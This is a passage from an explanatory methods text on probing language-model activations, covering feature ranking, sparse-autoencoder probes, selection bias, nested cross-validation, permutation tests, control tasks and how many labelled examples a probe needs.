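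The methods also shared a first step. To save computing time, each started from only the 1,024 neurons in a layer with the largest mean difference, so the table mostly compares ways of refining a mean-difference ranking. Optimal sparse probing started from only the top 50 and often reached its one-minute time limit.

All the scores come from held-out data, but choosing the best layer for each property by those same scores inflates every row somewhat. It's unclear from the description whether the initial filter used only training data, but this matters little with thousands of examples per property. The formula in the previous section gives an apparent accuracy of about 56% for the best eight of 16,384 pure-noise neurons chosen on 5,000 examples.

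Gurnee and colleagues reported a failure that is especially relevant to known-answer questions. They used true and false completions of factual sentences to look for neurons that respond to falsehood. Probes on small sets of neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, they suspect the probe detected a reaction to unexpected completions rather than falsehood itself.

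### Sparse-autoencoder latents against ordinary probes

If single neurons don't match concepts well, researchers can try to construct features that do. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels on many activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer vector of *latents*, most of which are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that vector. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number that are nonzero at once is its L0. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, so that a yes/no property depends on just a few latents and a probe can learn it from little data.

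In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, whose tasks ranged from spotting the phrase "living room" to guessing which headlines made the front page. Most of their experiments used layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. They ranked the latents by absolute mean difference on the training prompts, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

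To measure how much such a probe helps, they imagined a practitioner who already has a "quiver" of five standard methods, including ridge-penalized logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, she picks the method with the highest validation AUC and records its test AUC. Then she adds the SAE probes to the set and chooses again. The benefit of the SAE probes is the change in test AUC. Choosing by test AUC instead would have favoured the SAE probes because there were more of them to try.

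With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, separately, the share of yes examples from 5% to 95%. There was no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the practitioner chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. Some of those choices are weak evidence that SAEs help, because many methods have a perfect validation AUC with very few examples and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAEs. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

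The ranking used only training prompts, but Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they chose k and the SAEs partly by test AUC. That leak favours the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they lost. There may also be a leak in the validation scores. If the ranking used all the training examples before cross-validation split them, the SAE probes would score too high in validation and the practitioner would choose them too often. Comparing test AUCs directly avoids this problem, and the SAE probes won that comparison on only 2.2% of datasets.

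Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. They used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a prompt, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, using learnt weights, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

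Latents have one practical advantage because researchers have already used language models to write descriptions of many of them. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a single latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another latent reached 0.99 on several news-topic tasks, apparently by detecting the length of the text. A latent can rank highly by detecting anything that separates the classes, including accidents of how someone assembled the questions. After the first latent led Kantamneni and colleagues to look, they ran the logistic regression over a large body of other text and confirmed that it had learnt the same punctuation shortcut.

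### A pair of neurons that the ranking misses

The pairs mentioned earlier, which single-feature rankings miss, can even predict the answer perfectly. Suppose neuron B contains only noise, which is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3 whatever the answer is. Neuron A contains the same noise, plus 1 if the answer is yes or minus 1 if it is no.

| Noise | A when the answer is yes | A when the answer is no | B for either answer |
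|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

B has the same values for both answers, so its mean difference, F-statistic and mutual information are all zero and it ranks last. A ranks higher, but its AUC is only 0.72 because the noise is larger than the signal. But A − B is +1 for every yes and −1 for every no, so using both neurons gives an AUC of 1.

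In a real model, the noise might be the question's topic or length. Logistic regression on both neurons learns the subtraction, just as it cancels topic in Marks and Tegmark's analysis. A difference-of-means probe doesn't, because it gives B a weight of zero.

L1 selection and optimal sparse probing could also find the pair, but only if B is still a candidate. Gurnee and colleagues first applied a mean-difference filter, which would have removed B. So their finding that joint methods do little better than single-neuron scores doesn't show that such pairs are rare.

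### Redundant copies and mismatched scales

A ranking can also fill all k places with copies of the same signal. Suppose each of k features has standard deviation 1 and shifts by δ in the direction of the right answer, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. A probe that adds them up has accuracy

Φ( δ · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ) )

With δ = 0.5, one feature gives 69% accuracy. Ten such features give 94% if their noise is independent, but only 71% if it is correlated with ρ = 0.8. Ten slightly weaker features with δ = 0.4 and independent noise would give 90%. Ranking features one at a time would still select the correlated ones over these, because each scores higher on its own.

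Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, address this problem when choosing layers for a hallucination detector, since neighbouring layers hold much the same information. They pick the best layer first, then multiply every other layer's score by 1 − λc, where c is the largest absolute cosine similarity between that layer's average direction and that of any layer already chosen, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Within each chosen layer, they still rank the coordinates one at a time, so they can select near-copies there.

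Yao and colleagues base that ranking on the *Fisher score*, the squared difference between the class means divided by the sum of the two class variances, computed on training data. When the classes are the same size, the score equals the F-statistic multiplied by 2/n, where n is the total number of examples, so both give the same ranking.

The raw mean difference favours features with large values, which could matter a lot for SAE latents because most are zero most of the time. Suppose one latent is 5 on a tenth of the yes questions and zero on everything else, so its mean difference is 0.5. Another latent is always active, averages around 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and is 1 higher for yes. The raw difference ranks the second latent first, although with 100 questions its F is 1 and the first latent's is 5.6. For Pythia neurons the choice of ranking barely mattered, since the two scores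 in the table above differ by at most 0.001. Kantamneni and colleagues used the raw difference, which may have hurt their SAE probes, but on most datasets those probes lost by enough that a better ranking would have needed to improve them a lot to close the gap.

### Random neurons as a control

The best check on a ranking is to fit the same probe to features chosen at random. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used this control when predicting whether a model was about to give a false answer. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they collected 8,000 factual prompts, half of which had led to a false answer. To score each neuron, they measured how much the nonlinear function changed its value, took the difference between the mean changes for the two classes of prompt, and multiplied it by the neuron's weight on the layer's output. They kept as many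 neurons as there are numbers in one of the model's activations, which is less than 1% of its neurons.

The test was three-fold cross-validation, with the ranking repeated on each set of training folds and all phrasings of a fact kept in the same fold. These are the AUCs:

| Features | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
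| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Low-ranked neurons with high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Final-layer activation | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons (second row) do slightly better than the top-ranked neurons on all three models, so these results don't show that ranking helps. The top neurons do far better than the bottom ones, but the bottom ones are a poor control because they were selected for their lack of signal. The top neurons also beat a probe on the final layer's output, but neurons drawn from all layers do so even without ranking.

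Redundancy probably explains the result. The top-ranked neurons came mostly from the upper layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many of them carry overlapping information. The random sets were spread over the whole model. Once a probe has thousands of neurons, their variety may matter more than their individual strength.

The ranking was more useful when the probe could use only a few neurons. For budgets of 4 to 256 neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the top neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. They fitted and tested the probes on other question sets without reranking the neurons on the new labels. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the top neurons beat the random average at every budget, with the largest gains at the smallest budgets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the top neurons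 helped at budgets up to 64 for Mistral and 128 for Llama, but did not help at any budget for Qwen.

### Telling a good ranking from a good classifier

Researchers often judge a ranking by the accuracy of a probe on its top k neurons, but that accuracy also depends on the classifier, which can be strong enough to make up for a poor ranking or too weak to benefit from a good one. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two effects by pairing each of two classifiers with each of seven rankings. One classifier was linear, and the other assumed that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. Each classifier supplied one ranking, and a third ranking was based on mean differences. The other four were the reverses of these three and a random order. They tested every pairing on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute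 and layer in a multilingual model with 768 numbers per activation.

In almost half the combinations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. The bell-curve classifier was sometimes ahead because it memorized which words went with which labels. Antverg and Belinkov measured memorization by giving words arbitrary labels and checking how well each classifier learnt them. In other cases, the bell-curve classifier was far behind because few of the useful neurons had activations that followed a bell curve.

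The linear classifier also did better on small sets of neurons when they were chosen by the other classifier's ranking than by its own. A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same classifier for each ranking, and should preferably be repeated with another classifier.

The mean-difference ranking usually came third for accuracy, but it did best in a test of whether changing the chosen neurons changed the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov used class averages from the training data to shift the top neurons' values on test sentences away from one class and towards the other. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons turned 37% of the model's predictions into the same word with the other gender. In most cases the mean-difference ranking changed more predictions this way, with fewer neurons, than the other two. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference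 of means is better for steering a model, even when it is no better at classification.

### Do the same features come back in every fold?

To name the neurons that carry an answer, a researcher needs a ranking whose top neurons stay the same when the data change. Two random sets of k features out of d share k²/d on average, so two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 should share about 13. Antverg and Belinkov found that the mean-difference rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. The rankings came from different sentences in different languages, so this overlap is good evidence that the neurons respond to number in general.

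Overlap between folds is much weaker evidence of signal, because the training sets share most of their questions. If each of five folds selects the best 100 of 4,096 independent coordinates and none of them carries signal, k²/d predicts that two folds will have 2.4 selected coordinates in common, but a calculation that allows for the shared questions gives about 33. A coordinate's recurrence in several folds is therefore evidence of signal only if it exceeds what the same procedure produces on shuffled labels.

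A low overlap isn't necessarily bad either. If twenty neurons carry nearly the same signal and k is ten, small changes in the data will decide which ten rank highest, and the accuracy will hardly change. The selected set is then still usable for a readout, but it isn't a reliable list of the neurons responsible.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues combined their three lists by ranking neurons by the number of folds that selected them, then by average score. The combined list was built from all the data, so testing it on the same questions would have reintroduced the data leak. They used it only on the other question sets and kept the separate lists for cross-validation.

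### Selection or a ridge penalty?

A researcher who only wants accurate readouts can skip the ranking, give the probe every coordinate, and rely on a ridge penalty to control overfitting. Whether this works better than ranking depends mainly on how the signal is spread across coordinates. The table shows two extreme cases, each with 100 training questions, half yes and half no, and 4,096 independent coordinates. The signal is entirely in one coordinate in the first case and divided equally among all 4,096 in the second. In both, a probe with ideal weights would be 98% accurate. The probe in the table uses the difference between the class means as its direction, which balanced logistic regression also approaches as its ridge penalty becomes very heavy.

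| Coordinates kept | Accuracy, signal in one coordinate | Accuracy, signal spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 98% | 51% |
| Best 100 | 89% | 58% |
| All 4,096 | 72% | 72% |

These are expected accuracies on new questions, so they contain no selection bias. When the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates, selection removes thousands of others that contribute only noise. When the signal is spread out, each coordinate's share is too small to distinguish from chance, so selection discards most of the signal. Using every coordinate gives the same moderate accuracy in both cases.

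The evidence from real models is mostly closer to the second column. Kantamneni and colleagues found that accuracy rose with k on nearly every dataset, and that logistic regression on the full activation was most often the best method. The falsehood probe needed about a thousand neurons. Selection gave almost no improvement on Ambroise and McLachlan's gene data, described in the previous section. Tasks where one feature is enough tend to be simple, such as detecting "living room", for which a single latent had an AUC of 0.99. That latent's AUC dropped to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, because it responded to the English phrase.

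Selection may help when some of the labels are wrong. CoLA is a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of its labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the panel's. The probes were about equally accurate overall, but on the sentences where the two sets of labels differed, a single latent did better than a probe on 128 latents, and both did much better than ordinary logistic regression. A probe with one feature is less able to fit the labelling mistakes. However, this is one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues examined it because of how that latent behaved. When they flipped labels at random across all their datasets, SAE probes still did worse on average than probes that didn't use SAE latents.

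A researcher with a hundred questions usually doesn't know whether the signal is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across many. She can include "all coordinates" as one of the values of k in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, tune the ridge penalty at the same time, and select coordinates by rank only if that beats using all of them.

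## One hundred questions and 8,192 activation coordinates

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) fitted a probe to all 8,192 activation coordinates of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, with only 100 labelled examples. The examples were requests that conflict mildly with common values, such as asking for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and nearly always answered the other 58. The probe was trained to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question, using activations computed before it wrote anything.

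The known answers here are facts about the model's own behaviour. Five other language models classified each response, and the most common label became the label for the probe.

### How Jalal-Kamali tested the probe

He recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in every fourth layer of the model, for a total of 20 of its 80 layers. With 8,192 coordinates, a probe could fit 100 examples perfectly even if the labels were random, so he measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. He stratified the folds so that each set of 20 requests had eight or nine that led to a clarifying question.

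The probe was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. He chose the penalty strength by nested cross-validation, running the inner loop on the 80 requests outside each test fold.

He also ran a *permutation test*. At each layer he shuffled the 100 labels 200 times and reran the whole procedure each time, including the search for a penalty, to measure how well it scores when the labels have no real relation to the activations. If the inner loop compares ten penalties in five folds, each run at one layer needs 255 fits, so the original run and 200 shuffled runs at each of 20 layers need about a million. Each fit is quick because it uses at most 80 examples.

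The results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on the 42 requests and the accuracy on the 58. A probe that never predicted a clarifying question would be right 58% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, with a peak of 0.866. Jalal-Kamali reports that the probe beat its runs with shuffled labels at every layer from 4 onwards, and that from layer 16 onwards it scored higher than all 200 of those runs (p ≈ 0.005). He concludes that the activations already carry information about how the model will respond.

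Layer 0 is not on that list, although random guessing would reach its accuracy of 0.63 less than 1% of the time. This is probably because the five cross-validation probes share most of their training data, which makes their accuracy vary more than that of random guesses. Shuffling measures this extra variation, which the textbook formula for coin tosses omits.

### How much tuning a penalty can inflate accuracy

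The inner loop in this experiment keeps test scores from influencing only one choice, the penalty. A readout also requires choosing a layer, a token position and a threshold, and letting test scores influence any of these choices can inflate the accuracy.

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured how much tuning alone inflates apparent accuracy. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features and no difference between the classes. For each dataset they tried a range of settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error, and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new samples. The true error was 50%. The cross-validated error of the best setting averaged 37.8% for a classifier based on class averages and 41.7% for a support vector machine. In more than a fifth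 of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

This is a different leak from ranking features before the split, because Varma and Simon repeated the feature selection inside every fold. Here the inflation comes from picking the lowest of several noisy estimates. If k settings are equally bad and their estimates are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the lowest is below the true error is

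1 − (1/2)^k

which is already 97% for five settings.

Nested cross-validation removed the bias. It gave an error of 54.2% for the class-average classifier, slightly above the true 50%. The difference probably comes from the distributional bias described earlier, since Varma and Simon's outer loop left out one sample at a time from two equal classes. They attribute it to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be right, because the true error on random data is 50% for any number of training samples. Jalal-Kamali's stratified folds largely avoid the distributional bias.

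Tuning a ridge penalty probably causes less inflation than these figures show. Neighbouring penalties give nearly the same predictions, so trying ten of them is equivalent to far fewer than ten independent attempts. In Varma and Simon's class-average classifier, by contrast, the tuned setting also determined how many features had nonzero weight.

According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010 that a second problem can arise, which is overfitting the selection criterion itself. A long search may settle on a penalty that fits noise in the inner folds, making the probe worse on new questions than one with a sensible default. Nesting can measure this effect but not prevent it.

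### Token position and threshold

Jalal-Kamali used the last token of the prompt because it reflects the model's state just before responding. Fixing the position in advance like this cannot inflate the accuracy.

*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, using activations from either the word's last token or an average over all its tokens. The last token worked better for the last letter, scoring 0.31 above a baseline compared with 0.18 for the average, but the average worked better for the most frequent letter. The paper used the better option for each task, which favours lucky results, but checked that its conclusions also held with the other option. Choosing between the two in the inner loop would have removed this bias from the accuracy.

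Software can also pick the wrong token position. Acharya and colleagues at first located the last token with a method that fails when the software pads short prompts on the left, as it did for Google's Gemma-2 models. This error made Gemma-2-9B appear to name a word's first letter correctly only 10% of the time, though it was always right when generating text freely. Neither cross-validation nor shuffling would have detected the error.

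The risk of overfitting a threshold is easy to overlook because the threshold is a single number. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own results in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*. Their classifier uses statistics of a small model's output and the text of the question, not activations, to decide whether to accept the model's first answer to a maths problem or to sample five answers and take the most common. They scored each of 400 problems with a classifier fitted without it, but used the same scores to choose the threshold and to report the results. They chose the threshold that avoided the most sampling while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of always sampling.

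The accuracy retained was 98.1% to 98.8%, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues call these figures mildly optimistic, but they cannot measure the bias without a separate set of problems. Their rule adds to the bias because it picks a threshold that only just meets the 98% requirement, which it could have done through a little luck. Their confidence intervals are wide, but they computed them with the threshold held fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty from choosing it.

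If a probe's scores contain no signal and half of 100 questions have the answer yes, the threshold that works best on those questions gives an average accuracy of 56% instead of 50%. With 400 questions it gives 53%. The inflation should be smaller for a good probe, because few thresholds come close to the best accuracy. Logistic regression avoids the problem if the researcher keeps the usual cut-off at a probability of 0.5, because it fits the constant b on the training folds. The researcher can still adjust the threshold using held-out scores within those folds.

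### Choosing a layer

Acharya and colleagues measured how much reporting the best layer raises accuracy. They probed 12 layers in each model with about 800 examples per task, split into three folds that kept all uses of a word together. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. Reporting the best layer overall instead raised the accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

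They acknowledge that this selection was not fully nested. When fold A is the test fold, the layer is chosen partly by accuracy on fold B, which comes from a probe trained on A and C. The labels in A therefore still have some influence on the choice, and the true inflation could differ slightly from the measured one.

A rough calculation also gives a small bias. An accuracy of 0.85 on 800 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.013. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best layer's measured accuracy would exceed its true accuracy by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.02. The bias is smaller for real layers, because neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes and some layers are too poor to compete. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals, likewise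 notes that the bias may be negligible when a researcher compares only a few stable models.

Ranking features carries a much greater risk of overfitting than choosing a layer, because it selects from thousands of features instead of a dozen layers and adds up the chance errors that favored each selected feature. Choosing a single layer can inflate the result by no more than the chance error in one accuracy estimate.

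That luck is larger with fewer questions. For 100 requests and 20 independent, equally good layers, the same calculation gives an inflation of about 0.07. But the scores of the 11 layers Jalal-Kamali probed from 36 to 76 differ by only about 0.04, whereas independent errors would typically give a range of 0.11. The probes must therefore get mostly the same requests right and wrong. Any of those layers would have given at least 0.83, so picking the peak of 0.866 makes little difference. A single high-scoring layer between two low-scoring ones would deserve more suspicion.

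### Why 200 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/201

If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is just one more random labelling. Among 201 runs it is equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first with probability 1/201, or about 0.005. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that score at least as high as the real labels. With 200 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/201 however strong the signal is. Jalal-Kamali's p ≈ 0.005 is this minimum, so it does not distinguish a layer with an accuracy of 0.74 from one with 0.87.

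Many programs compute b/m instead, which gives zero when no shuffled run matches the real one. This is harmless for one test with a clear result, but not for thousands of tests. If someone tested 8,192 useless coordinates separately with 200 shuffles each, about 41 would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance. Correcting for multiple tests can't remove them, because the corrections multiply each p-value, and multiplying zero still gives zero.

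Testing 20 layers also requires a correction for multiple tests. The simplest, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The smallest possible corrected p-value is then 20/201, or 0.0995, so even a layer with perfect accuracy could not reach the usual 0.05 level. Reaching it would take at least 399 shuffles per layer. Holm's method is less strict overall, but it corrects the smallest p-value in the same way, so it has the same problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, is less strict still. With 16 of 20 layers at the minimum p-value, their corrected p-values would be about 0.006.

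One can also test the best layer directly by applying each shuffle to all 20 layers, recording the highest accuracy, and comparing the real peak with the 200 shuffled maxima. The smallest possible p-value is still 1/201, but it now accounts for the search across layers. In Jalal-Kamali's results, every shuffled run at each of the 16 layers from layer 16 onwards scored below that layer's real accuracy, which is at most 0.866. A shuffled run could therefore beat the real peak only at one of the four earliest layers, which is very unlikely.

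### Rerunning every step

A permutation test accounts only for the steps the researcher repeats on each shuffle. Suppose she picks the best 100 coordinates using the real labels, then shuffles the labels and refits only the probe. If the activations are pure noise, the real labels can score 99% while the shuffled ones stay near 50%, so the result looks highly significant. If she also repeats the ranking for every shuffle, the shuffled runs score about 99% too, and the result is no longer significant. Testing the whole procedure can therefore give a valid p-value even when the accuracy is inflated.

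Leaving out a less obvious step can also change a conclusion. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. His method subtracts a correction for superficial differences between those questions and a comparison set. The correction was an estimate, but the permutation test held it fixed. When Braun re-estimated it with different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the results of the shuffled runs. Including this variation raised the p-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

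### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling tests whether a procedure could reach its accuracy without any link between activations and labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) address a different problem, that a probe may recognise individual words and memorise their labels. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for each word's part of speech. In their *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

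| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network is barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

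The two controls give different results when a question set contains several versions of the same question. Suppose 100 items consist of 50 questions in two wordings each, and five-fold cross-validation splits the items at random. About 80% of the test items then have their other wording in the training set. If a control task gives each question a random label that both wordings share, a probe that matches the two wordings scores about 90%. Shuffling the 100 labels individually ignores the pairing, so the shuffled runs score about 50% and don't reveal the leak.

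Acharya and colleagues found that a probe could identify a word's most frequent letter with an accuracy of 1.000 when they used a pool of about 100 words and random splits. When they kept all uses of a word in the same fold, its accuracy was 0.358, little better than the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. A control task would have shown that the probe was memorising words, and the grouped split prevents this. Each of Jalal-Kamali's 100 requests occurs only once, so a control task on his data would be the same as shuffling the labels.

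*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real ones. In a control task, the word "love" always has the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb, and the best possible way to solve a control task is pure memorisation. This is a good reason not to use selectivity to measure how much grammar the activations contain. The objection matters less if the aim is only to find out whether a probe could have scored highly by memorising.

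Shuffling labels within groups combines the two ideas. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover the answer. Copying worked more often from early positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations from the same position a common random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which left position as informative as before. The real probes beat this second control by an average AUC of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they must detect more than position. The comparison slightly favours the real probes, because the control probes reused penalties tuned for the real ones. With known-answer questions on several topics, one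 could similarly shuffle labels only within each topic.

### Wording of the request or state of the model?

Even a probe that passes both controls may be detecting something superficial. When Acharya and colleagues asked how often a letter occurs in a word, the word's length alone predicted the answer with an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for always guessing the most common answer, because only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link to length, so a probe that measured only length could beat every shuffled run.

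Jalal-Kamali tested for this by fitting the same kind of probe to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. That probe reached 0.72, probably because requests that prompt a clarifying question tend to be more ambiguous and any competent model represents that. Much of the accuracy of the larger model's probe may therefore come from the wording of the requests. The remaining 14 points could reflect the larger model's tendency to ask for clarification, but he acknowledges that the larger model may just represent the wording in more detail.

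He therefore changed the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. He computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 40 from half of the requests and added multiples of it to the activations while the model responded to the other half. The model asked clarifying questions on 40% of requests without the intervention, 86% with the strongest push one way and 0% with the strongest push the other. Removing the direction from every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the halves. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. He had chosen layer 40 after measuring accuracy on all 100 requests, including the test half, but such a small leak could hardly produce effects of this size.

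The difference of means gave similar directions on the two halves, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical). Directions fitted with a ridge penalty had a similarity of only 0.29. Both methods ranked the test requests about equally well, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means and 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge. With 50 training examples, two probes can therefore be about equally accurate even if only one finds a direction that another sample would reproduce.

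## How many labelled examples are enough: a bias audit and an honesty probe

A probe may score close to chance because the model doesn't encode the answer, or because the researcher had too few questions to detect it. Keeping every choice inside the folds removes selection bias from the score, but leaves chance error, which depends on the number of questions. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) work out how many questions are needed to tell the two explanations apart. They study audits for social bias, in which an auditor fits a probe to predict an attribute, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and wants to know whether a low score means the model doesn't encode that attribute.

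### How far AUC strays from 0.5 by chance

Suppose a finished probe scores n₁ held-out yes questions and n₀ held-out no questions, and its scores have nothing to do with the answers. Every ordering of the questions is then equally likely. The AUC averages 0.5 and, if there are no ties, its variance is exactly

(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)

For example, two questions of each kind can be ordered in six ways, with AUCs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their variance is 5/48, which matches the formula.

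The standard deviation is 0.058 for 50 yes and 50 no questions, and 0.082 for 25 of each. The larger set forms 2,500 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each question appears in 50 of them, so a single yes question with an unluckily low score makes many pairs come out wrong at once. For 2,500 independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 0.01.

To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the AUC must exceed 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations. That means an AUC of about 0.60 with 50 + 50 held-out questions and 0.64 with 25 + 25.

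When the classes are unequal, the standard deviation depends mostly on the size of the smaller one. With 10 questions of each kind, it is 0.132. Raising only the number of "no" questions from 10 to 1,000 reduces it to 0.092, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.091.

### Why cross-validated scores spread more widely

The formula assumes that the probe was trained on separate questions before being tested. In cross-validation, each question also helps train the probes that score questions in other folds. Suppose two questions in different folds have similar activations and randomly assigned labels. Each question pushes the probe that scores the other towards its own label, so both readouts tend to be right if the labels match and wrong if they differ. Because the readouts tend to be right or wrong together, the AUC varies more than it would with independent questions.

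Hai and Li measured this extra variation by replacing the activations with random noise and running their whole procedure on it. They fitted ridge-penalized logistic regressions with five-fold cross-validation, grouped so that sentences with the same context stayed together, and averaged the AUC over five random divisions into folds. Across 11 combinations of sample size and other settings, most of them repeated 1,000 times, the standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's. They chose to multiply the formula by 1.4, to leave a margin. Since noise contains no signal, a test at the 5% level should find one in 5% of the runs:

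| Standard deviation used in the test | Actual rate of false positives |
|---|---|
| Formula divided by √5 | 22% to 32% |
| Formula | 7% to 11% |
| Formula multiplied by 1.4 | 2% to 4% |

The first row shows the result of treating the five random splits as independent experiments, even though all five AUCs come from the same questions.

With the factor of 1.4, a cross-validated probe on 50 + 50 questions needs an AUC of 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.4 × 0.058, or about 0.63. A probe fitted on 50 of those questions and tested on the other 25 + 25 needs almost the same AUC, because multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4 has nearly the same effect as halving the number of test questions. But the cross-validated probes should be better, because they train on 80 questions instead of 50.

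The factor of 1.4 comes from Hai and Li's protocol and may not suit others. Their noise vectors had 64 or 768 entries, and the inflation was largest with 768. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model they tested, have 3,584. In another run, they drew 1,000 sentences from a pool of 680, so some appeared more than once. The standard deviation was then 1.92 times the formula's, and even the corrected test gave 12% false positives. A permutation test that reruns the whole procedure measures the spread for the data at hand, so the factor is most useful for planning, before data are collected.

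### Error bars around an accuracy

Accuracy has the same problem. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied this for brain scans, where classifiers also have many features and few samples. He simulated two classes that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier, and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. He repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the range containing 90% of the differences, in percentage points, next to the error bar a researcher would compute from the spread of scores across folds.

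| Samples | Leave-one-out: actual error | Leave-one-out: computed error bar | 50 random splits: actual error | 50 random splits: computed error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

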